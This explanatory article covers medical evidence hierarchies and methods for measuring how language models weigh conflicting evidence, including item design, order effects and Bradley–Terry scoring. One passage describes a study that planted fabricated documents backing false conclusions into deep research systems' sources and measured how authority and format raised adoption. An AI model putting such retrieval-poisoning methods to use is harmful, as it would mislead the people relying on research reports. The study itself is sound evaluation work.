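# Measuring how language models rank kinds of evidence, and what the ranking shows about their reasoning

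## Kinds of evidence and the orders proposed for them

An evidence hierarchy is a published ranking of kinds of evidence by how well they guard against error. Most come from medicine. Large language models also give some kinds of evidence more weight than others when they answer questions from documents that disagree, and researchers can measure the ranking they follow. To judge that ranking, researchers need some idea of what a good one would look like, which doctors, statisticians and philosophers have argued over for decades.

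In an invented example, five kinds of evidence conflict on whether a tablet prevents migraine. A systematic review pools nine randomized trials and finds no benefit. A newer randomized trial, larger than any of the nine, finds a modest benefit. A cohort study of 20,000 patients finds a large one. A professor of neurology thinks the tablet cannot work because the body breaks it down too fast. A patient writes that her migraines stopped within a month of starting it.

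### What each kind of evidence guards against

The patient's story rules out few other explanations for the improvement. Migraine comes and goes, and people tend to try a new tablet when their attacks are at their worst, so many of them would have improved over the next month anyway. More such stories would not fix this. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, the philosopher John Worrall (2002) gives the example of a large group of people who take vitamin C and all get over their colds within a week. Their recovery is no evidence for vitamin C until someone compares them with people who did not take it.

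The professor has seen many patients and knows some pharmacology, so one odd case is less likely to mislead them. But striking cases are easier to remember, and a reader cannot check what the professor's judgment was based on. Reasoning from mechanism also fails fairly often, because more happens in the body than the mechanism describes.

A cohort study follows people who received a treatment and people who did not, and compares their outcomes. This accounts for natural recovery but not for confounding, in which other differences between the groups affect the outcome. For example, the treated patients may have been younger or had better doctors. Investigators can adjust only for the differences they measured.

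In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, rather than the preferences of doctors or patients. This reduces selection bias and confounding, as *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* explains. Double blinding, in which neither patients nor investigators know who is taking what, reduces bias in how people behave and how they assess the results. A single trial can still produce a very unusual result by chance.

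Systematic reviewers search for every study on a question, appraise each one and usually combine the results statistically. This guards against freak results and against picking the studies one likes, but it cannot recover studies that nobody published. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Anyone reviewing only the published trials would have counted 48 positive trials and three that were not.

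The usual ranking follows this order because each kind of evidence rules out some source of error that the kind below it allows.

### The Oxford levels and GRADE

A widely used fixed order is the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence (March 2009)*. The Centre's members drew up the original version in 1998 for doctors on call, who sometimes have to decide in the middle of the night. The table has a column for each sort of clinical question. For treatments and harms the column runs like this:

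| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomized trials with broadly consistent results |
| 1b | One randomized trial with a narrow confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with its data) |
| 1c | "All or none": all patients died before the treatment existed and some now survive, or some died and now none do |
| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies with broadly consistent results |
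| 2b | One cohort study, or a low-quality randomized trial (for example, under 80% follow-up) |
| 2c | Outcomes research; ecological studies, which compare whole populations |
| 3a | Systematic review of case-control studies with broadly consistent results |
| 3b | One case-control study, which starts from people with and without the outcome and looks back at their treatment |
| 4 | Case series; poor-quality cohort and case-control studies |
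| 5 | Expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or reasoning from physiology, laboratory research or first principles |

In the Oxford table, the migraine review is at 1a, the new trial at 1b, the cohort study at 2b and the professor's opinion at 5. The table has no row for the patient's story. A case series, which is a report on several patients who all had the treatment, ranks above expert opinion, but one person's story is not a case series. Anyone who marks a model wrong for trusting the story over the professor is therefore using a rule that is not in the table.

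Row 2b places a trial that loses more than a fifth of its participants at the same level as a cohort study. The order also depends on the question. For prognosis, the likely course of a disease, systematic reviews of cohort studies that follow patients from an early point rank highest, because there is no treatment to randomize. Other schemes are similar to Oxford's at the top but differ more below it. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review of rating systems for health and social interventions, found eight that used a hierarchy of study designs. All eight put randomized trials first, but many also ranked the different non-randomized designs, and their rankings varied.

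GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluations) is less rigid. Over 100 organizations endorse it, by the count in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Raters take a whole body of evidence, one outcome at a time, and end with a certainty of high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. The raters can then go down one or two levels for each of five problems:

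- risk of bias in how investigators ran the studies;
- imprecision, where the plausible range of effects would support different decisions;
- inconsistency between studies;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones that matter;
- publication bias.

Ratings can also go up, though this is rarer. Core GRADE, a simplified version from 2025, keeps two grounds for raising them, a large effect and a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Guyatt and colleagues set thresholds for a large effect using relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. Raters consider going up one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because a hidden confounder is unlikely to be strong enough to produce such a ratio. Guyatt and colleagues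 give the example of sleeping position and sudden infant death, where observational studies found an odds ratio of 4.46 for babies sleeping on their front, enough for one level. They also warn that confounding can produce a dose-response gradient. Coffee once showed one with pancreatic cancer because heavier smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

These moves can reverse the order in the migraine case. Suppose the patients in the new trial knew which tablet they had, a third of them dropped out, and the estimate was imprecise. Raters might take off one level for bias and one for imprecision, which leaves the trial at low. Suppose also that the cohort study was careful and found a relative risk of 0.4. Its rating rises from low to moderate, above the trial's. Other raters might disagree, and BMJ Best Practice concedes that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently.

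GRADE and the Oxford table also rate different things. *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* (Sarker, Mollá and Paris, 2017) uses "level of evidence" for the reliability of a single article and "quality of evidence" for the combined evidence from all the articles. A model with five documents in its prompt has to assess both the individual documents and the evidence they provide together.

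### The case against a fixed order

Worrall criticizes the special standing of the randomized trial. He thinks the argument that persuaded most doctors is that random allocation balances the two groups on every factor, known and unknown. Taken literally, this is false. A bad imbalance on any one factor is improbable, and such imbalances would be rare over endless repetitions, but investigators randomize only once, and there may be a great many factors. If twenty factors matter and each independently has a 5% chance of being badly imbalanced, the chance that at least one is badly imbalanced is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

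Randomization can leave some factors unbalanced between groups, but these imbalances push the result in both directions, and a properly calculated confidence interval already allows for their combined effect. This gives randomized trials an advantage over cohort studies, where the imbalances may all push the result the same way by an unknown amount. Randomization doesn't correct problems that arise afterward, such as dropouts or broken blinding.

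Worrall's other point, that evidence from outside randomized trials can be conclusive, is harder to answer. Everyone accepts that penicillin works for pneumonia and that removing the appendix can help in acute appendicitis, without having waited for a randomized trial, and nobody regards these treatments as second-best cases. If so, the hierarchy needs a justification that also explains these exceptions, and Worrall does not find one in the literature of evidence-based medicine.

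Nancy Cartwright (2011), also a philosopher, argues that a sound trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people enrolled. Whether it will work for a doctor's own patients depends on facts about them that the trial did not provide. A local cohort study may help more with that question than a perfect trial from another continent.

Evidence from the bottom of the order is most useful for detecting rare harms. Suppose the migraine tablet causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. About nine in ten trials that gave it to 1,000 people would include no cases. The first sign will probably be a doctor's report of a single case, much as William McBride warned about thalidomide and birth defects in a short letter to *The Lancet* in 1961. GRADE now allows for some uncontrolled evidence of this kind. Guyatt and colleagues describe an uncontrolled study of more than 97,000 people who had a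 colonoscopy, which found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Because hardly anyone suffers either within a given month without the procedure, they treat the result as high-certainty evidence of harm.

Some critics want to keep the hierarchy but revise it. In 2016, M. Hassan Murad and colleagues proposed a pyramid with wavy lines between the study designs, to show that a good cohort study can rank above a poor trial. They also took systematic reviews off the top and made them a lens for viewing the other evidence, arguing that a review is only as good as the studies in it.

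Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, argues that medicine should stop using evidence hierarchies altogether, including the most sophisticated. *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (Stegenga, 2013) builds on Arrow's theorem in economics, which shows that no rule for merging several people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions all at once. Stegenga treats each kind of evidence as a voter and proves a similar result for merging kinds of evidence into one overall verdict. How much this matters depends on whether the conditions are plausible for evidence, which is open to doubt because evidence can carry information about strength that a ranking of options leaves out.

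Christopher Blunt objects in *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies* that any hierarchy has people appraise each piece of evidence in isolation. The professor's remark about how fast the body breaks down the tablet is weak evidence by itself, but it might explain the whole disagreement if the nine older trials used a quick-release tablet and the new one used a slow-release version.

### What the defenders reply, and what a test needs

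In the documents accompanying its 2011 revision of the Oxford levels, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine presents the order as a guide to where the best evidence is *likely* to be. It asks the reader to picture five closed boxes, holding systematic reviews, randomized trials, cohort studies, case series and reasoning from mechanism. A doctor with only a few minutes should open the box of reviews first. A PubMed search for warfarin and atrial fibrillation returned 2,175 articles, too many for a doctor on a ward to read, and a filter for randomized trials reduced them to seven.

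The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine gives a counterexample to its own scheme. A possibly biased organization publishes a review that leaves out relevant studies and favours a treatment, while a large, well-run trial finds no benefit. Adding levels could handle this case, but it would make the scheme too slow to use, and new exceptions would still arise. The Centre suggests that simple orders may lead to better decisions on average. It asks users to apply judgment, but admits that hierarchies tend to discourage this.

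This is a reasonable argument for using the levels as a search tool, but not as an answer key. In *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (2021), Jesper Jerkert distinguishes four possible meanings of the order and finds two credible: that the higher type of evidence is typically stronger, or that it is ideally stronger. Neither meaning implies that a particular review is stronger evidence than a particular trial.

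Software that ranks evidence by type can easily overlook differences in quality. *Med-R2* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical question-answering system that sorts documents into nine levels of evidence. A document at level *e* scores 10 − *e*, so the top level counts nine times as much as the bottom one, other things being equal. When documents contradict each other, the system discards the lower-rated ones. If a biased review contradicted a good trial, a filter like this would discard the trial because reviews rank higher.

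No single order is right for every question, so a researcher who wants to grade a language model's ranking first has to state which scheme they are using, for what sort of question, and with what assumptions about how well each study was done. For example, a researcher can defend the standard that a randomized trial outweighs a cohort study on the effect of a treatment when every study is competently run, but not the unqualified claim that trials beat cohort studies.

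The researcher also has to distinguish evidence type, source and content, which occur together in real documents. The evidence type is the kind of support offered, the source is the person or body the claim comes from, and the content is what the text reports, such as the size of the effect or the number of dropouts. The example of the professor of neurology combines type and source, because "expert opinion" is a type of evidence while "professor" describes a source, who could also report a randomized trial. If a model's answer agrees with the professor, the reason may be the title or the argument about the body breaking down the tablet. Finding out which requires a comparison that changes one and holds the other fixed.

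### How people weigh sources and stories

People respond to sources even when the content stays the same. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines, for instance, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23% of cases when the source was trusted and about 7% when it was distrusted, although the students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later this difference in opinion had disappeared, apparently because the students still knew the content but had stopped connecting it with the source.

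Traci Freling and colleagues pooled 61 studies in 2020 and found that whether statistics or anecdotes persuade more depends on how emotionally involved people are. Statistics persuade more when the stakes feel low or the decision concerns someone else, while anecdotes do when the threat is severe, the issue concerns health, or people are deciding for themselves. The patient's story should therefore be most persuasive to a migraine sufferer reading about the tablet. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the same habits, but the human results don't show whether they have.

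### Language models, and two meanings of preference

A language model is a neural network that its developers train on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The text a user gives it is the prompt, which here might contain the question about the tablet and the five documents. At each step the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the program picks one, and the process repeats. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", a researcher can often read off the probability of each answer, say 0.70 for yes and 0.30 for no. If the probability of yes falls to 0.62 when the patient's story is removed, the story influenced the answer, and the change in log-odds gives its weight of evidence. Where a company does not disclose the probabilities, the researcher can repeat the question many times and count the answers. Models that write out their reasoning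 first are harder to measure, because the final probabilities depend on that reasoning, which can vary between runs.

A model also has prior knowledge from its training. When asked about a famous drug such as aspirin, it could agree with the systematic review without weighing the documents in the prompt, because it had already learned the answer. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two texts in the prompt disagree, or when a text disagrees with what the model learned. Both kinds are common in medicine. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) found that all 24 models they tested accepted low-quality findings too readily.

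Economists have long studied what people prefer either by asking them or by watching what they choose. Surveys that put a price on clean air ask, and the answers are called stated preferences. Watching choices to find revealed preferences goes back to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. A shopper who buys apples when pears were just as affordable has revealed a preference for apples. Stated and revealed preferences often differ. A language model likewise has a stated ranking, the order it gives when asked which evidence is more credible, and a revealed ranking, the order a researcher infers from its answers when the evidence conflicts. The revealed ranking may be no more accurate than the stated one, because choices can depend on things other than preference. A shopper may always take the nearest tin because it is easy to reach, and a model's answer may agree with the cohort study because that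 study came last in the prompt.

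## Building a fair set of test items

Suppose a model accepts a randomized trial's conclusion over a cohort study's. The type of evidence may explain the choice, but so may the trial's text being longer, sounding more technical, coming from a better-known publisher or appearing first in the prompt. To isolate the effect of evidence type, a researcher writes items in which only the type changes. Holding more features fixed makes the result easier to interpret, but it also makes the text less like what a model receives in ordinary use.

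### An early test on real web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built test items that resemble ordinary use. They used GPT-4 to generate contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the most relevant passage, averaging about 365 words. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and answered the question. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it. For example, a passage paired with five opponents in both orders is in ten contests, and if the model's answer agrees with it in seven, its win rate is 70%.

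In four of the five models, passages closer in meaning to the question won much more often. The exception was GPT-4, which was tested on a sample of only 38 passages. Readability made no difference. The researchers then edited the "yes" passages and measured the win rates again. Because any edit might change an answer, they compared these edits with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, or rewriting a passage in technical or more objective language, either had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence to state that the passage was about the question raised the win rate a lot.

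Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too heavily on relevance and mostly ignored signs of quality that people care about. Their finding applies to models from 2023, and to style more than type of evidence. The instructions for the edits were to leave the content alone, so adding references to a blog post did not turn it into a trial. Later researchers invented facts so that models could not draw on prior knowledge, matched lengths exactly, and used templates to vary the wording. Some found that style matters a good deal.

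### Real or invented facts

When test items use real facts, a model's prior knowledge can affect its answer. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models preferred evidence that agreed with their prior beliefs. Wan and colleagues told their models to use only the passages, but an instruction cannot remove prior knowledge. They also dropped any passage that did not lead the model to the answer it supported when it was paired with a blank page. This removed mislabelled passages, but it probably also removed some that failed only because they conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The remaining passages would then be more persuasive, on average, than the original set.

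A model can recall much less from its training when the facts are invented. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote a program that fills templates with made-up names, dates and relationships, and used it to build 1,000 small fictional worlds. The program also sets the right answer in each world. A researcher testing types of evidence can invent a drug and first ask the question without any documents, to check that the model doesn't already favour one answer. The researcher has to choose the drug's name carefully, because one ending in "-statin" would suggest a cholesterol drug.

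General beliefs about what sort of thing happens can still affect a model's ratings when the particulars are invented. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, made up a village and asked six models how likely it was that spirits had caused various local events, such as a summer fever. When nobody in the village endorsed these explanations, the models' average ratings ranged from 0 to 7 out of 100. Ratings that low have little room to fall, and a source that doesn't raise them might still raise the rating of a more plausible claim.

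Invented facts also cannot be used to test whether a model's ranking leads it to true answers about the world, or how evidence competes with prior knowledge. Both tests need real facts. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 real facts and contradicted each with a false statement. For each model, they kept only the facts it got right without the false statement, so they knew the statement conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. They also asked about every fact in two ways, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, because models can lean towards "no" whatever the question.

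### Real or invented sources

When test items name real publishers, a model may be reacting to the publisher's reputation rather than the type of evidence. A review from Cochrane, a network known for its systematic reviews, differs from a story on a health forum in both. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by putting fictional place names into typical American newspaper titles. But a test with invented names cannot measure how a model treats *The Lancet*, and it leaves out information that a sensible reader would use. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that giving models background on the media outlets helped them resolve conflicts between documents.

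For a test of evidence type, the simplest solution is to give every text the same source. That source has to be an expert, because one of the texts is an expert opinion. One option is to have an unnamed neurologist write every text, summarizing a trial in one version and giving a personal judgment in another. Every text, including the patient's story, then has a neurologist's endorsement, which probably narrows the gap between the story and the expert opinion.

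A researcher can study source and type together by testing every combination. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) does this with mundane invented questions, such as which cabinet a binder is in. It varies the source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence and whether the records share an origin, which makes eight conditions.

### A bare label or a full description

The smallest possible change to a test item is to its label, such as replacing "a systematic review found" with "a cohort study found". This keeps almost everything else the same, but it tests only how the model reacts to a name. A model could have learned that claims near the words "systematic review" tend to be true without being able to use any knowledge of how reviewers work.

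Describing the method without naming it tests whether the model can use the method's features. But a description takes more words than a name, and it brings in the quality of the study. For example, a description of a trial either mentions blinding or omits it, and a reader could reasonably react to either. If the description includes statistics, the researcher has to check that they are possible. Models are poor at checking this themselves, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that prompts that lowered their trust in impossible statistics also lowered their trust in valid ones.

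Running the items with the label alone, the description alone and both together helps show whether a model's ranking depends on the label. If the model ranks trials higher only when the word "trial" appears, it is responding to the word rather than to the study design described.

### One topic or many

Guan's study shows how much the topic can matter. The six models rated the credibility of short, deliberately meaningless statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was about a call to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Guan attributed it sometimes to a particle physicist and sometimes to a spiritual leader. People had rated the same statements in an earlier study across 24 countries, and those in the sample Guan used gave the physicist 0.64 points more. But when each model answered once as itself and once in the role of a survey participant, the spiritual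 leader scored higher in ten of the twelve tests, and the other two were practically ties.

Guan then kept the sentence structure but changed the vocabulary. The new call to "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry" is just as empty, but the physicist now scored higher in ten of the twelve tests, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings dropped. A researcher who used only one set would have reported a general preference for one source. Each set had only two statements, so the result shows that the preference can reverse but not how often it does.

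Giving the sources a track record did not remove the effect of subject matter. In the invented village, two men forecast the state of the river for twenty weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. Guan then had one of them endorse an explanation of some local event. In five of the six models, the better forecaster's endorsement raised the rating of a natural explanation, such as a fever starting in the goat pens, by 18 to 30 points more than the worse forecaster's did. It raised the rating of a spiritual explanation of the same events by at most 6 points more. This is partly because the spiritual explanations started with very low ratings. When Guan told the models that they had grown up in a village where everyone knew spirits to be real, those ratings started higher, and the gap between natural and spiritual explanations closed in one of the five models but remained in the other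 four.

A model's ranking of evidence types could easily depend on the topic. It might rank trials above personal stories on whether a drug lowers blood pressure but not on what the drug is like to take, and it would arguably be right. Items on one topic therefore cannot establish a general ranking. Items on many topics can support a general ranking for the fields they cover, and they show how much the ranking varies between fields. They take longer to write, and every question has to be one on which all the evidence types could exist. If randomized trials are one of the types, for example, the set cannot include a question about who built a medieval bridge, because no trial could test it.

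### Length, wording and format

A longer document can give more reasons to believe it, so the texts should be equally long. Equal word counts are not enough, as Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. They showed four small models 160 words supporting one side of a question, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. Many of the questions came from Wan and colleagues. Splitting the text raised the probability of that side's answer, relative to its rival, by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order stayed the same. Four records also have more headings than one, so the researchers ran a control in which both versions had the same headings and the same number of characters and tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Splitting the text still raised the relative probability in every comparison.

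Wording also affects how persuasive a statement is. Du and colleagues phrased each false statement in 19 ways, with ten templates for each. Averaged over 16 models, formal phrasing and appeals to an authority made a statement more persuasive than expected by chance, and hedges such as "might be" made it less so. Baby talk, as in "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London", was also unusually persuasive, though it offers no evidence. A researcher who writes the trials in formal prose and the patients' stories in a chatty voice will therefore measure a mixture of register and evidence type. Writing both in the same register fixes this, but patients don't write like methods sections, so formal versions of their stories are less realistic.

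This seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, who found that technical and objective language did not help, but both results could be right because the tasks were different. Du and colleagues set one short statement against what the model already knew, while Wan and colleagues set two long passages against each other.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied authority and format separately. They studied deep research systems, which search the web in many steps and then write a report. For each of 100 research questions, they made up a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it, with three levels of institutional authority and four formats. They added up to three of these documents to the material a system could retrieve and counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion. No reports endorsed it when none of these documents were added. The averages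 below cover two open-source systems, each running on three different language models.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the institution | Academic paper format | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Format of the document | High authority | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media or forum post 37.5% |

The gap between papers and posts was 23.5 percentage points, compared with 14.8 between high and low authority. In Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, the authority gap was larger. Adoption fell from 54% for high authority to 8% for low authority, and from 54% for papers to 28% for posts.

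The authority comparison is cleaner than the format comparison. Zhu and colleagues' instructions for generating the documents required equally good writing at every level of authority, so that only the publisher and web address would change. For format, the instructions set a length of 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper and 120 to 300 for a post. In the shortened examples, the paper also reports a benchmark on 100 systems with error figures, which the post leaves out. The 23.5 points therefore reflect greater length and more detail as well as the academic format. Real papers are also longer and more detailed than real posts, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of how a system responds to one or the other in practice. Isolating the effect of format would require a paper and a post of the same length with the same figures.

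### Both orders of presentation

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two texts, then choose again with the texts swapped. Depending on the model, the swap changed which text it chose in 24% to 53% of pairs. Order also affects more capable models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research paper with a copy containing a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in one order but not the other.

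Document order mattered less in some other tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 English documents and moved the only one containing the answer to different places. Accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points in the smallest model and by only 2.1 in GPT-5.2, but the models never had to choose between conflicting documents. Xiao and Yu tested that choice and detected no order effect in nine of ten recent models when they put all the evidence in the prompt. When the models had to search for the documents and open them, putting the one supporting the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 points.

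A researcher cannot subtract a standard correction for position bias, because its direction varies. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the first of four pieces of evidence accounted for 59% of the influence on one small model's answers in one kind of conflict, where an equal share would be 25%. *MillStone* cites an experiment in which larger models favoured later evidence. Shuffling the evidence spreads the bias evenly across evidence types on average, but each answer is still biased. Running each item in both orders balances the bias exactly and also shows how large it is.

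Even when each pair is shown in both orders, averaging the answers can understate a model's preference. Suppose we measure preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and that a model's preference for trials is worth 0.5 and being first is worth 2. With the trial first, the total is 2.5 and the model sides with the trial 92% of the time. With the trial second, the total is −1.5 and the model sides with it 18% of the time. The average is 55%, but without position bias it would have been 62%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the correct 0.5. The only drawback of using both orders is that it doubles the number of prompts.

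### A design for five evidence types

The five kinds of evidence from the migraine example form ten pairs. In this design, each pair appears on 40 topics, five from each of eight fields in which people run trials, such as medicine, farming and teaching. Each topic has three wordings. Every item compares two invented options, here the tablets Quenavil and Dorsenil, so neither answer is a "no" and the two conclusions are equally long. Only the label and one sentence of description change between evidence types, and all five descriptions have 20 words:

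| Label | Description |
|---|---|
| a systematic review | The reviewers searched for every trial comparing the two tablets, judged the quality of each one and pooled the results. |
| a randomized trial | Chance decided which of the tablets each patient took, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which it was. |
| a cohort study | Doctors chose a tablet for each patient as usual, and the investigators then counted the attacks in the two groups. |
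| an expert opinion | The neurologist has treated many patients with both of the tablets and gives a personal judgment without citing any studies. |
| a personal story | One patient took each of the tablets for three months and then described how many attacks she had on each. |

A complete item for the trial and the cohort study looks like this:

> **Document 1.** A neurologist uses a randomized trial to compare Quenavil with Dorsenil for preventing migraine. Chance decided which tablet each patient took, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which it was. The neurologist concludes that Quenavil prevents more attacks.
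>
> **Document 2.** A neurologist uses a cohort study to compare Quenavil with Dorsenil for preventing migraine. Doctors chose a tablet for each patient as usual, and investigators then counted the attacks in each group. The neurologist concludes that Dorsenil prevents more attacks.
>
> **Question.** Which tablet prevents more migraine attacks, Quenavil or Dorsenil? Answer with one name.

Each document has 44 words. The item is presented with the documents in both orders, then in both orders again with the conclusions swapped so that the trial favours Dorsenil. A model that always follows the first document, or always answers "Quenavil", will agree with the trial in two of these four prompts. Only a model that responds to the evidence type will agree with the trial in all four. When an item compares a review with a trial, the texts also need dates that make the trial newer, or a reader may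 assume that the review already includes it.

This gives 4,800 prompts (10 pairs × 40 topics × 3 wordings × 2 orders × 2 assignments of the conclusions). Another 1,200 prompts compare each evidence type with itself, for example one trial with another. In these prompts, the evidence type cannot favour either answer, so any consistent preference must come from position, the names or the wording.

Each pair of types gets 480 prompts, twelve on each of 40 topics. The twelve prompts on a topic are close copies of one another, so a model's answers to them may not be independent. If all 480 answers were independent, they would estimate a preference near 50% to within about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the model sides with the same evidence type in all twelve prompts on each topic, the researcher has only 40 independent observations, and the margin is about 15 points. The researcher would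 then need more topics, rather than more wordings, to narrow it.

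## Asking the model for its ranking

The quickest way to learn how a model ranks kinds of evidence is to ask it. A researcher can ask it to rank all five kinds, rate each one, or choose between two at a time. Each format leaves out some information, so a model's stated ranking can change with the format.

### Lists, ratings and pairs

Asking for a full ranking takes only one prompt, but it does not allow ties. A model that gives cohort studies and expert opinions equal weight must still put one above the other, and the ranking does not show how much the weights of adjacent items differ. The order in which the prompt names the options can also affect the answer. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to pick five of six criteria for judging news sites and rank them, and a program supplied the criteria in random order. Fifty people did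 the same task. Factual accuracy came first in nearly every list, whether from a person or the model. The model consistently ranked ownership transparency in its top three, while people rarely chose it and often put it last when they did. The rankings do not show how much less transparency mattered to people than accuracy.

Ratings allow ties and show how large the gaps are, but the numbers have no fixed meaning. A gap of ten points is large for a model that rates everything between 70 and 90. Scores can also bunch together at one end. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two texts directly to judge which sounded more certain, because earlier software that scored each text separately gave uniformly high scores.

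*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) gives the usual argument for comparing items in pairs, that choosing between two items is easier than rating them and produces more consistent data. But when a model is forced to choose, indifference may look like a 50–50 split or a habit of picking whichever option comes first. Belem and colleagues used a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle, which lets a model report a tie but also lets it avoid hard comparisons.

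A model that answers "it depends" may favour trials on some questions and personal stories on others, which is different from ranking them equally. Averaging its answers would make the two look tied. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a contrast of this sort when models recommended papers for a seminar. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. A researcher who gets "it depends" should ask what it depends on, then repeat the question with that detail filled in.

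In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) made eight models choose between pairs drawn from ten types of evidence, from systematic reviews to popular consensus. Lee tested each of the 45 pairs in seven professional fields, at three levels of severity and with three deadlines. Some models favoured scientific evidence, while others favoured pattern recognition or lived experience. When Lee compared ten types of source instead, the models' rankings largely agreed, favouring institutions. But each model wrote its own dilemma before choosing, so some of the disagreement about evidence may come from the different dilemmas.

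### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model converts pairwise choices into one score for each item. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and chess ratings are based on it. If evidence types *i* and *j* have scores *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, then

> P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

The probability that *i* wins is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference is also the log-odds that *i* wins.

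In an invented example, a researcher asks a model which of two evidence types is more credible on whether a treatment works. Each of the six pairs comes up 100 times, half in each order. The rows show how often each type won:

| | Against review | Against trial | Against cohort study | Against story | Total wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | – | 60 | 82 | 95 | 237 | 2.90 |
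| Randomized trial | 40 | – | 75 | 92 | 207 | 2.48 |
| Cohort study | 18 | 25 | – | 80 | 123 | 1.38 |
| Personal story | 5 | 8 | 20 | – | 33 | 0 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the researcher can set the story's score to 0. The cohort study beat the story 80 to 20, and the natural logarithm of 80/20 is 1.39, which is a good first guess for the cohort study's score. The trial beat the cohort study 75 to 25, which adds 1.10, and the review beat the trial 60 to 40, which adds another 0.41. A computer then adjusts the scores until the formula predicts each type's total number of wins across all six pairs. Here the adjustment is tiny because the choices are consistent. The fitted scores predict that the review beats the story 95% of the time, which matches the observed result.

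The method fails if one type of evidence loses every comparison, because no finite score is low enough for it. This probably happens often with stated rankings, since a model may reject the personal story every time. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a penalized version that still gives finite scores.

Suppose a second model compares each pair 100 times and prefers trials to cohort studies, cohort studies to expert opinions, and expert opinions to trials, each 70 times. It might prefer trials to cohort studies because they randomize, cohort studies to opinions because they have data, and opinions to trials because an expert can consider the individual patient. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these preferences. Each type has 100 wins in total, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same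 score and predicts 50% for every pair. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the language model was indifferent, even though it has a clear preference in every pair.

### Ties

The basic formula does not account for ties. A simple fix is to count each tie as half a win for each side. Ocampo and colleagues counted it as a full win for each, which gives ties more weight. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes two older extensions of the formula that predict how often ties occur.

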